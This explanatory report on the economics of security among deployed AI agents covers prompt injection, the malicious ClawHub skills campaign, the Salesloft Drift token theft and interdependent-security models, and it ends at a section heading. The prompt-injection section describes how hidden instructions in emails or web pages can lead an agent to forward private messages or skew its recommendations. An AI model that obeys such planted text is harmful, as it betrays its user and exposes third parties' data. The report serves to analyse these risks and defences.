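# Security as a Shared Problem Among Deployed AI Agents, and the Loss of Trust After Incidents

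## What is a shared AI agent ecosystem, and when is its security an externality?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps for a user. The model produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions, such as searching an inbox or paying for a ticket. Few agents are built by a single company. An agent ecosystem consists of the models, the agent products, third-party add-ons, the marketplaces that distribute those add-ons, the credentials (passwords, access tokens, payment cards) and the users. A weakness in one part can cause losses for people who had no say in how its owner protected it. Economists call such a loss an externality when no price, contract or law shifts it to the party that could have prevented it.

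### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent carries out a task for the user, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues make this distinction in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, where they describe agentic tools as opening files, running commands and using outside services without waiting for the user at each step. Tang and Saadé (2026) add in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that an agent works out its intermediate steps as it goes, so minutes or hours can pass between a person's intention and the software's action.

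An AI agent works in a loop, which the security engineer Rescorla (2026) describes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. A program around the model, the "agent wrapper", sends the model the user's request along with a list of tools and a description of each. If the task needs a tool, the model replies with a specially formatted request for it. The wrapper runs the tool, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the model produces an ordinary reply. To arrange a meeting, an agent might call one tool that checks when two colleagues are free and another that sends the invitation. Adding a tool and its description gives an agent a new ability without retraining the model. Agents therefore gain abilities quickly, and code written by strangers can easily end up inside them.

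A chatbot's mistake does damage only if somebody acts on it, but an agent with access to email, files and payments can send, delete or spend before anyone has read its output. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, though purchases need the user's approval. The more permissions the user has granted, the more damage a failure can do. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, makes this point about users in particular.

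AI agents still have far fewer users than chatbots. About half of US adults use chatbots (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026), and OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had 5 million weekly users in June (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). By mid-October, Codex and a sister product, ChatGPT for Work, had more than 40 million combined, according to the Chinese news site 新浪科技 (*Tibo的Codex翻盘记*, 2026). That is about one-thirtieth of OpenAI's weekly users. The June and October counts don't give a clean growth rate because the second includes an extra product.

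Personal agents are newer. Within weeks of the launch of Meta's Muse, over 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT in some form. That total is an upper limit on how many people could be using Dots now.

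### One booking and the parties behind it

Suppose a manager at an engineering firm asks the firm's AI agent to book a trip that a client proposed by email. The wrapper passes this to the model, which generates a request to search the inbox. The search returns the client's email, which gives the dates and city. The model then calls a flight-search extension, which the firm installed from a marketplace. An extension is anything a third party adds to an agent: a skill (written instructions for a type of task), a plugin, a connector to an outside service, or a tool server that offers functions over a network. The extension queries an airline and returns a list of fares. The agent signs in to the airline's site, the manager approves the payment, and the agent writes to the client with the arrival time.

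| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and, usually, the computers that run it | The text the agent sends it, including the emails |
| Agent developer | The wrapper, the built-in tools, and which actions wait for approval | The sequence of steps, where it keeps logs |
| Extension author | The flight-search code, its description and every later update | The queries that reach it, such as dates, route and perhaps a name |
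| Marketplace | Which extensions it lists, checks and removes | The code an author submits, and seldom what happens after installation |
| Deployer (the engineering firm) | Which agent and extensions staff may use, and which accounts those reach | Its own accounts, plus whatever logs the agent developer supplies |
| User (the manager) | The request and the approvals | The agent's summary and the approval screen |
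| Airline and other sites | Their own pages, and whether to admit agents at all | A login and a payment that may look like a person's |
| Client and other correspondents | What they write | The messages that come back |

Nobody in this chain sees all of it. The firm cannot inspect the model, and the model developer does not know what the extension does with the queries it receives. The airline may not know that it is dealing with software. Some companies would rather not deal with AI agents. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, listed United Airlines and eBay among businesses moving to block them in November 2026.

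One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops both the Dots agent and its models. Even so, Dots can use more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail, Slack and Instacart (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*). Users also add their own material, such as skills, which they can share with one another. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use skills. A compromised extension can do harm directly through its code and also through the text it returns, which goes straight into the model's input. Attackers have already exploited this by planting malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent extensions.

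The client matters most for the economics because the client's words, address and travel plans pass through the systems of several companies that the client did not choose. In Rescorla's medical example, software transcribes a doctor's appointment, and the patient's data may pass from the health care provider to a transcription company, a model provider and a records company. The health care provider chose the transcription company, and the patient has no dealings with it.

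### Prompt injection

The agent in the example has to act on the client's email, but anyone else can write to that inbox too. Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads, such as a page, an email or a file, make it act for the attacker. In the Frontier Model Forum's illustration, a message from an unknown sender directs an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The attacker needs no password and never breaks into the firm's computers. Rescorla cites a milder, real case. In 2025 a researcher found 18 papers on a preprint site with hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favourable verdict, though it is unclear how well this worked.

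Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program treats whatever a customer types into the "name" box as a name, even when it looks like a command. But a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, but they do not reliably stop the model from treating data as instructions. Training the model to ignore every request in an email would not help either, because the manager wants the agent to do what the client's email proposes, and that request arrives in the same form and through the same channel as a hostile one.

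Developers have several partial defences. They train models to prioritise the user's instructions over those in outside content, run classifiers that flag suspicious text, and place hard limits outside the model, such as a confirmation step before a money transfer. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that training on fresh attack patterns lowered the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini, but calls the problem "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Rescorla says that no robust defence is known and that there may not be one with current model designs.

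The most promising approach limits what a deceived model can do. A design called CaMeL converts the user's request into code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in an email cannot issue a new command. The Frontier Model Forum credits it with a firm guarantee rather than a statistical one. Rescorla accepts that such designs can block harmful actions but points out that they do not protect the model's judgement. In the travel case, such a design could stop the agent from forwarding the inbox, but the agent could still recommend a hotel because of manipulative text on that hotel's web page.

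The Forum also describes a blunter proposal, that no agent should have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The travel assistant needs all three. The firm could restrict outgoing mail to approved addresses, but then the assistant could not write to a new hotel. The firm would bear all of that inconvenience, while part of the benefit would go to the people whose messages are in the inbox.

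### Private cost and social cost

An externality is a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others and is not reflected in prices. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The private cost of a choice is the cost to the chooser, and the social cost also includes the cost to everyone else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yearly security review costs the author of the flight-search extension $20,000 and lowers the chance of a compromise from 10% to 2%. A compromise would cost the author $50,000 in repairs and lost sales, and would cost deployers, users and their correspondents $950,000. The review saves the author an average of $4,000 a year (8% of $50,000), so an author who considers only their own finances will skip it. It saves everyone together, including the author, $80,000 (8% of $1,000,000). At any price between $4,000 and $80,000, the review is worth buying for the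 group but not for the author. Internalising the cost means making the $76,000 saved by others count in the author's decision.

Weak security is not always an externality. If a hobbyist runs an agent on a personal computer and loses the files on it, the loss falls on the person who took the risk. If the engineering firm's contract obliges the agent developer to cover losses from a breach, the developer has a reason to prevent one, and the price of the product can reflect the risk. The client has no contract with the agent developer, the extension author or the marketplace, so a flaw whose risk is priced in between the two companies can still be an externality for the client. How far it is an externality depends on who could have prevented the harm, who suffers it, and whether a contract or a court can make the first compensate the second.

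Benefits can also spill over, and some of them are public goods, which one party can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can easily be excluded. One example is a published description of a new attack and how to detect it. Every agent developer can use it, including those who contributed nothing, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to do the work. The firm's restriction on outgoing mail, by contrast, protects mainly the firm and its correspondents. A marketplace's screening falls in between, because it serves everybody who installs from that marketplace but nobody else. Formal models of security spending start from these distinctions and predict how far protection will fall short.

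### The three shared costs

Direct harm to outsiders is the easiest externality to recognise because it involves an identifiable victim, a specific event and a loss that can in principle be measured in money. For example, an attacker obtains the client's messages through the firm's agent, and the client loses a negotiation or has to deal with fraud.

Attack knowledge is harder to trace to anyone. An attacker who works out how to deceive a poorly defended agent keeps the method, so the next attempt, perhaps on another company's agent, takes less work. The company whose product the attacker learned on bears none of the harm from those later attacks on others. Rescorla describes a similar process for image-recognition systems, where attackers can develop a deceptive input on a model they control and use it against one they cannot access, because the two often behave alike. How often attacks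 transfer between agents has to be measured separately, since agents differ in their tools and permissions as well as their models. Google guards against the possibility by reproducing publicly disclosed attacks internally and checking its own products against them.

After a well-publicised failure, some users lose trust in all agents and stop delegating work to them, so careful developers lose business along with the careless one. Part of the lost business is only a transfer, because a customer who moves from a careless developer to a careful one does society little harm and may do it some good. The loss to society is the useful work that people no longer delegate to any agent.

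Trust here means willingness to give an agent a task, or access to an account, when the user would lose something if the agent failed. Trustworthiness is how reliably the agent does what its user wants, including when somebody is trying to subvert it. Users can trust an agent more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Tang and Saadé worry mainly about too much trust, with people relying on agents while the wider risks remain unaddressed. On that view, a fall in trust after an incident can be a healthy correction. It does harm when users lose trust in agents that would have served them well.

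A trust spillover, meaning a change in trust in one agent caused by another's conduct, can therefore be fair or unfair. If two agents run on the same model and load the same extension, a user who learns that one has failed has good reason to doubt the other. The spillover is unfair if the agents share only the label "AI agent", because the second developer then loses trust over the first one's mistake. Most users cannot tell which case applies.

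Defining trust by delegation also separates it from the attitudes people report in surveys. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, based on a December 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, found that nearly two-thirds used AI in daily life while distrust remained common. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) measures delegation more directly. Of the 1,106 employed adults surveyed, 20% said AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. This figure is only a rough guide to trust in agents, because it covers all AI tools and people may delegate because an employer insists or the tool is cheap.

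People's willingness to give an agent access also depends on what is at stake. Someone may let an agent read their inbox but not give it their payment card. 송 puts AI's share of Black Friday payments in 2026 at under 1%. Caution may be part of the reason, and limited availability is another. OpenAI did not open Wallet, its payment feature, to US subscribers on the $20 plan until five days after the sales.

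## Who pays when a shared part of the ecosystem is compromised?

The client in the travel example could lose money through software that other companies chose. Two real incidents put many people in a similar position. In January and February 2026, attackers uploaded large numbers of malicious extensions, called skills, to ClawHub, the marketplace for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales-software company Salesloft supplied to other businesses, and used the tokens to copy those businesses' data. ClawHub's users had at least chosen to install the skills that were used to steal from them, whereas most of the people whose details leaked through Drift had probably never heard of it.

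### How attackers filled ClawHub

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, where it can run commands, change files and operate online accounts. An installed skill has the same access as the agent, according to Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory*.

Publishing a skill cost almost nothing. The Hacker News (2026) reported that anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-hosting site GitHub could upload one. ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities or require a reviewer to approve the code. An attacker who lost one account could return with a new one a week later, or immediately with one opened in advance. The malware was probably a bigger expense. Most of the malicious skills steered Mac users to Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi (2026), the security firm that exposed the campaign.

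*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. Koi published its findings the next day. On 3 February the OpenClaw community announced that it had removed the malicious skills by hand, though Antiy found that it had missed some.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and connectors for Google's office software. In the main campaign, the documentation told users that the skill needed an extra program, which was the malware. This tricked the person reading the instructions, so it did not depend on prompt injection. Atomic Stealer copies passwords saved in the browser and in the Mac's own password store, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, documents, chat logs from the messaging app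 Telegram, and the keys developers use to log in to servers. Cryptocurrency users were the main target. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, which covers the first week of February, found that 54% of the malicious skills were aimed at them.

A few skills worked differently. Koi found two that did what they promised but also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another, which posed as a weather tool, copied the file where OpenClaw stored its keys for paid AI services. Anyone who has such a key can use the service at the owner's expense.

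Antiy traced 1,184 malicious packages to only twelve accounts, and the two busiest had uploaded 1,067 of them, or 90%. Bitdefender identified fourteen accounts and saw one upload a new malicious skill every few minutes, presumably by script. The number of people involved is unknown. One person can run several accounts, and Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 skills it found to what looked like a single campaign.

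### Why the ClawHub totals disagree

The published totals range from 341 to 1,184, mainly because the firms counted on different days and included different things.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | Every skill then on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Bitdefender | Early February | Its first scans of the marketplace | Almost 900 (nearly 20%) |
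| Antiy | 5 February | Every package ever uploaded, including those since removed | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | The marketplace after two weeks of growth | 824 of more than 10,700 (under 8%) |

Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell by a third because the marketplace had almost quadrupled in size. Either figure could mislead on its own, since the share gives some indication of the risk in picking a skill at random, and the number gives some indication of how active the attackers had been. Koi's count of 824 is close to Bitdefender's "almost 900", but Bitdefender's percentage implies a marketplace of roughly 4,500 skills, less than half the size of the one in Koi's update.

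Publication dates explain only part of the difference, since Antiy's total is higher than the one Koi published eleven days later. Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already deleted, and the firms may also disagree about what counts as a separate package. Their figures for the busiest account differ just as widely. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports 314 skills from that account on 2 February, with the number still rising. Bitdefender reports 354, which matches the account's uploads on 31 January alone in Antiy's timeline. Antiy's full total for the account is 677.

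Deciding what is malicious also takes judgement. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, examined one skill that none of them flagged, because the file held only instructions and the malware was hosted elsewhere online. VirusTotal used a language model to read the instructions and work out where they led. It also separated deliberate malware from careless skills, such as those with passwords in plain text. Studies that count both report much higher figures. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness, though most of these may not have been attacks.

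Koi, Bitdefender and Antiy promote their security products alongside their findings, so they have some incentive to report alarming numbers. But Koi published the name of every skill in its first count, which lets others check the count.

### Who bore the losses from ClawHub

The maintainers of OpenClaw lost time and some reputation. They removed skills by hand, and the project's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting suspicious ones. Outside security firms did much of the investigation without charging the project, and gained publicity from it. Nothing suggests that the maintainers compensated users for their losses. Letting strangers publish within a week helped the marketplace grow, but people other than the maintainers bore most of the risk.

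The users who followed the false instructions probably lost the most. They could change their passwords, but there is usually no bank that can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. They also had no obvious person to sue, because the uploaders were anonymous and ClawHub was a community registry that had not sold them anything.

Some of the loss fell on people who had installed nothing. A thief who copies a Telegram chat log from one computer also gets the messages of everyone else in the chat. Employers were exposed as well. While monitoring business networks, Bitdefender found hundreds of cases in which staff had installed OpenClaw on company machines, often without the employer's knowledge. It advised companies to investigate every such installation as a potential security incident, which takes staff time even when nothing was stolen.

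Honest skill developers suffered more directly than through general suspicion. Bitdefender concluded that attackers had probably taken over several legitimate GitHub accounts to make malicious skills look trustworthy. One account from 2016 had published both clean and malicious packages, which is typical of a hijacking. Another account's name differed by one letter from a real developer's. People who came across these skills could easily have blamed the wrong person.

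| Who | What they lost | Compensation | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenClaw's maintainers) | Time spent on removal and new safeguards, some reputation | Free detection work by security firms | Skills removed, but no cost |
| Direct customers (users who installed the skills) | Passwords, wallets, keys, files, and the time to replace them | None reported | Downloads of some packages |
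| Outsiders (correspondents, employers) | Private messages, the cost of investigations | None reported | Installations in business networks, but no losses |
| Honest competitors (other skill authors) | Control of their accounts, confusion with impostors, lost users | None reported | A few affected accounts |

Koi, VirusTotal and Bitdefender describe what the malware could take, but they do not report how many computers it infected or how much money was stolen. The closest figure to a victim count comes from Antiy, which found 60 malicious packages still available on ClawHub with a total of 14,285 downloads, or about 240 each. ClawHub removed most of the other malicious packages sooner, so there is little reason to assume they were downloaded as often. If they had been, the total would exceed a quarter of a million.

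Even an exact download total would not measure harm. Some downloads may have come from researchers scanning the marketplace. Some users must have stopped when a skill asked for an extra program, and others had little worth stealing. If 1% of the 14,285 downloads led to an infection and each victim lost $100, the total loss would be about $14,000. If 10% did and each victim lost $10,000, it would be about $14 million. These rates and losses are invented, but either set is consistent with the published download count. The same caution applies to a later campaign that Li and colleagues mention, in which malicious skills reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. Some of these were on the automated systems that developers use to build and test software, which may install the same package many times.

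### How one theft at Salesloft reached hundreds of firms

Drift chatted with visitors on companies' websites. It had less freedom to act than agents such as OpenClaw, but it held the same kind of standing permission. To pass on what visitors told it, Drift needed access to each company's other systems, often including its customer records at Salesforce, a large provider of customer databases. Companies granted that access with an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one online service act inside another without a password and works for anyone who holds it.

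According to Salesloft's statements in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. When CyberScoop reported on the company's update, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or why it kept the tokens in that cloud environment.

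*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce databases. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers' main purpose was to collect these credentials. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every token that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft at first believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. A week later, Google found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised all customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

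The theft spread widely because one supplier held credentials for many firms' systems. The attackers did not have to break into each firm separately, and a firm's own passwords and staff training made little difference because the requests came through a connection the firm had approved. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, but the victims' shared use of it helped the attackers because the same queries worked everywhere. Google and the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare both logged a tool whose name refers to fetching data from multiple organisations. The final copying at Cloudflare took just over three minutes, so each additional victim required little extra effort.

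Cloudflare (2025) published the fullest account by an affected firm. The attackers had copied the text of its customer-support cases, including contact details and anything customers had typed. Customers sometimes paste passwords or access keys into such cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

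Only Cloudflare's customers could replace the credentials for other companies' services that they had shared with Cloudflare. The attackers finished copying the data on 17 August, Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, and Cloudflare notified its customers on 2 September. The customers were therefore at risk for 16 days before they knew to replace the credentials.

The damage from the Drift theft may have spread further. Gainsight, whose software helps firms manage customer relationships, had confirmed that it was a victim. In November 2025, Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reported that intruders might have used Gainsight's connection to Salesforce to reach its customers' data there. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reported Google's estimate that more than 200 Salesforce databases were affected. The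 attackers said they had entered Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft, which is plausible given what they had searched for in August, but the only evidence is their own claim.

### Who bore the losses from Drift

Salesloft paid much of the cost itself. It hired investigators and took Drift offline in September. Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products and, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about the platform, restored all except Drift on 7 September. In March 2026 the merged company, Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would gradually retire Drift and refer the remaining customers to another supplier, 1mind. The theft may have hastened that decision, but the announcement gave only strategic reasons, so the product's full value should not be counted as a loss from the breach.

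The main burden on direct customers was staff time. Cloudflare brought together its security, legal, product and communications teams, replaced credentials across its outside services, and began changing some of them weekly. It published no estimate of the cost. Firms that lost no data also had work to do. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, yet it replaced every secret associated with the product and asked its own suppliers whether they had been affected. One supplier had not answered when Sophos published its notice.

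Cloudflare also took responsibility towards its own customers, writing that when the tools it selects are compromised, "we own the consequences". It apologized, investigated and issued 104 new tokens. Its statement included no offer to pay customers for the time they would spend replacing their own credentials, so part of the expense still fell on them.

Individuals were further removed from the decision to use Drift. In October 2025, plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in Georgia against Salesloft and AppFolio, a property-software company, over the alleged exposure of more than 72,000 people's personal information. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports that these people had dealt with real-estate firms that used AppFolio. A tenant of one of those firms would have been three steps removed from Salesloft, since the landlord chose AppFolio and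 AppFolio chose Drift.

Salesloft's competitors could gain as well as lose from the breach. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* predicted that they might look safer for a while, even though their products depend on the same kind of connection. 1mind has now received Drift's customers by agreement. The clearest harm to blameless suppliers came from customers' precautions. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce database, then readmitted them one at a time with new secrets and stricter controls, so even suppliers with no link to Salesloft temporarily lost their connection and had to regain it.

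| Who | What they lost | Compensation | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (Salesloft) | Investigation costs, Drift's time offline, customers, legal costs | Any insurance payment is private | No public total |
| Direct customers (firms that used Drift) | Copied data, staff time, customers' goodwill | Any refund or contract payment is private | Some firms' tokens and cases, but no costs |
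| Outsiders (those firms' customers, and individuals) | Privacy, time spent replacing credentials, a higher risk of fraud | Claims in court | People exposed in some cases, but no resulting fraud |
| Honest competitors (other connected suppliers) | Interrupted connections, extra security checks | None reported; some rivals gained customers | Nothing |

The most commonly cited figure for the theft, 700 firms, comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The number of firms that lost data could lie between the two, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may have kept quiet. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives figures of about 760 Salesforce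 databases and 1.5 billion records.

None of these numbers measures how much damage a firm suffered. Cloudflare and a small company with a dozen customer records would each count as one organisation. A record might be a publicly listed business telephone number or a support case containing a working password. Cloudflare detected no misuse of its 104 tokens, but a single working password in another firm's data could have given an attacker access to that firm's whole cloud account. The counts also exclude the response costs of companies like Sophos, which had work to do whether or not anyone had taken their data.

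A proper estimate would add the losses the theft caused to what everyone spent on responding, then subtract any payments that only moved money from one victim to another. The losses caused by the theft are especially hard to establish. If a criminal defrauds somebody in 2026 using an address and telephone number, those details may have come from Drift, Gainsight or an unrelated breach years earlier.

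### Who can claim

Courts could in principle move some of these costs back to the companies whose security failed. By September 2025, people whose data had leaked had filed 14 lawsuits against Salesforce, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025). They also sued some of Salesforce's customers, including the credit bureau TransUnion and the insurer Allianz Life, which data thieves had also targeted. Salesforce said nobody had breached its own platform.

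These suits cannot be used to measure Drift's harm because they also cover other thefts from Salesforce customers in 2025, including some in which attackers deceived employees. A federal judge combined 13 of the suits in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). In May, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the combined case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* lists a hearing on that request for 29 October 2026, more than a year after the thefts.

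The plaintiffs in Georgia have sued Salesloft itself, which is closer to the source of the failure, but they may struggle to show an injury that a court will recognise. In April 2026 a federal court in Georgia dismissed an unrelated suit over a breach at a cryptocurrency-machine operator that affected about 26,000 people. The thief had obtained names, telephone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and the company had taken more than a year to begin telling the victims. The court still considered the risk of identity theft too speculative to give the plaintiff a right to sue, according to Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing in data breach* (2026). By that reasoning, a tenant whose details leaked through Drift would have to wait for a fraud and then trace it to Salesloft. A tenant who cannot do so bears the loss, and Salesloft has no reason to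 consider that loss when deciding how much to spend on protecting tokens.

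## Why do firms acting sensibly leave the whole under-protected?

Firms that depend on one another can harm themselves, as well as outsiders, by spending too little on security. Even if each firm judges its own interest correctly, all of them may end up worse off than if they had all paid for protection. Economists have studied this problem for more than twenty years, mostly using banks, airlines and computer networks as examples, and several papers extended the analysis to AI in 2026.

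### Incentives in the wrong place

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that systems often fail because the party able to protect them is not the party that suffers when they fail. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

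Anderson also pointed out that software markets reward speed. A product with many users attracts developers, whose work attracts more users, so a maker often gains more by being early than by being safe. ClawHub's lax rules for new publishers fit this incentive. The problem is worse when buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, because they then have no reason to pay extra for the secure one.

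How badly incentives fail also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort. Checking a marketplace for malicious skills works roughly like this, since each extra hour finds a few more, no matter who does the checking. A firm ignores the gain to everyone else, so it stops checking when another hour would cost it more than it would gain. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free-ride. On ClawHub, security firms with products to promote did much of the checking.

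In the weakest-link case, safety depends on whoever does least. An OpenClaw user who installs ten skills gives each one the agent's full access to the computer, so nine careful authors cannot make up for a careless one. An author who knows that another skill is easy to compromise gains little from taking extra care. The party with the least to gain from security relative to its costs therefore sets the level of security for everyone.

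In the best-defender case, security depends only on the greatest single effort. When a model developer trains its model to resist a new kind of prompt injection, it protects every agent built on that model, and a weaker defence of the same kind from someone else adds little. Because one successful defence is enough, each party that could provide it would rather wait for another to do so.

Adding parties tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. ClawHub's rapid growth brought in more people who might report a bad skill, but also many more skills that could be bad.

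### Two firms that expose each other

Varian's cases describe a single system that everyone shares. Agents more often belong to separate firms that each have their own accounts to protect but are connected, so trouble at one can spread to the others. This situation, in which each party's risk depends on the protection the others choose, is called interdependent security. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled it with airlines in *Interdependent Security*. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta and was transferred at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

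In this example, two firms have agents with access to each other's systems. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of suffering a breach of its own (p = 0.2) and a 10% chance of passing one to its partner (q = 0.1). A breach costs the victim $1,000,000 (L). Protection costs $240,000 (c) and stops a firm from being the source of a breach. It does not stop a breach that arrives through the partner, because the firm has approved that connection. Drift's customers were likewise exposed through a connection they had approved.

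The firm's expected cost depends on both choices:

| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm protects** | $240,000 | $340,000 |
| **Firm does not protect** | $200,000 | $280,000 |

If both firms protect, each pays $240,000 and faces no risk. A firm that protects alone pays the same but still has a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000 through its partner, which adds an expected loss of $100,000. A firm that leaves protection to its partner pays nothing but has a 20% chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $200,000. If neither protects, each expects to lose $200,000 through its own weakness and another $80,000 through its partner's. The partner's weakness adds $80,000 rather than $100,000 because Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second breach does no further damage, so it matters only in the 80% of cases in which the firm's own weakness has not already led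 to a breach.

Not protecting is cheaper in both columns, by $40,000 if the partner protects and by $60,000 if it does not. So neither firm protects, and each expects to lose $280,000. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. Yet each would save $40,000 if both protected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever the cost of protection lies between pL, here $200,000, and pL + (1 − p)qL, here $280,000.

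Protection saves a firm pL, or $200,000, if its partner is protected, but only p(1 − q)L, or $180,000, if the partner is not, because the firm may still suffer a breach through its partner. If protection costs less than $180,000, both firms protect whatever they expect of each other. Between $180,000 and $200,000, each protects only if it expects the other to, so either both protect or neither does. Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example falls in that range, with a cost of 185 against a loss of 1,000. Such firms need only assurance about each other, whereas firms facing a cost of $240,000 would break a promise to protect unless something enforced it.

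### From two firms to fifty

The effect of adding firms depends on whether one breach can harm many of them. A bomb explodes only once, and as more airlines join, a dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular one. The return on protection stays close to $181,000. A computer intruder, however, can move from one unprotected firm to all its partners. In Kunreuther and Heal's network version, each unprotected partner adds its own 10% chance of passing on a breach.

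If none of 50 firms is protected, a firm that protects itself benefits only if no breach reaches it from the other 49. The chance of that is 0.9 to the 49th power, or about 0.57%. In that case protection saves the firm an average of $200,000, so the expected saving is 0.57% of that, or about $1,150.

| Firms, all others unprotected | Return to protecting alone, airline version | Return to protecting alone, network version | Expected loss per firm if nobody protects, network version |
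|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $280,000 |
| 10 | $180,900 | $77,500 | $690,000 |
| 50 | $180,900 | $1,150 | $995,000 |

Firms gain more from acting together as the return to acting alone disappears. If all 50 firms in the network protected themselves, each would pay $240,000 instead of losing almost $1,000,000. Goodwill would not lead firms to do this one at a time. Even if a firm that protected itself alone counted the benefit to the other 49 as its own, the total return would be only about $26,000, because those firms would go on infecting one another.

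The Drift theft resembles the network version, since one supplier's failure opened hundreds of databases. A stolen cryptocurrency wallet is more like the bomb, because a thief can empty it only once. But the fall to $1,150 depends heavily on the assumption that one breach does as much damage as fifty. If a second thief takes different data, or changes records that the first only copied, losses add up, and protection saves the firm $200,000 whatever its partners do. The return then no longer collapses, but firms would still refuse to pay $240,000 for protection and so remain under-protected.

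The return to protection also depends on how likely each partner is to pass on an infection. If each of 49 partners has a 10% chance, at least one will almost certainly pass on a breach. If each has a 0.1% chance, the only firm to protect itself would still get a return of about $190,000. Most pairs of firms that use agents have no direct connection, so a low chance is plausible for ordinary partners and a high one for a shared supplier.

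### How a few firms can bring in the rest

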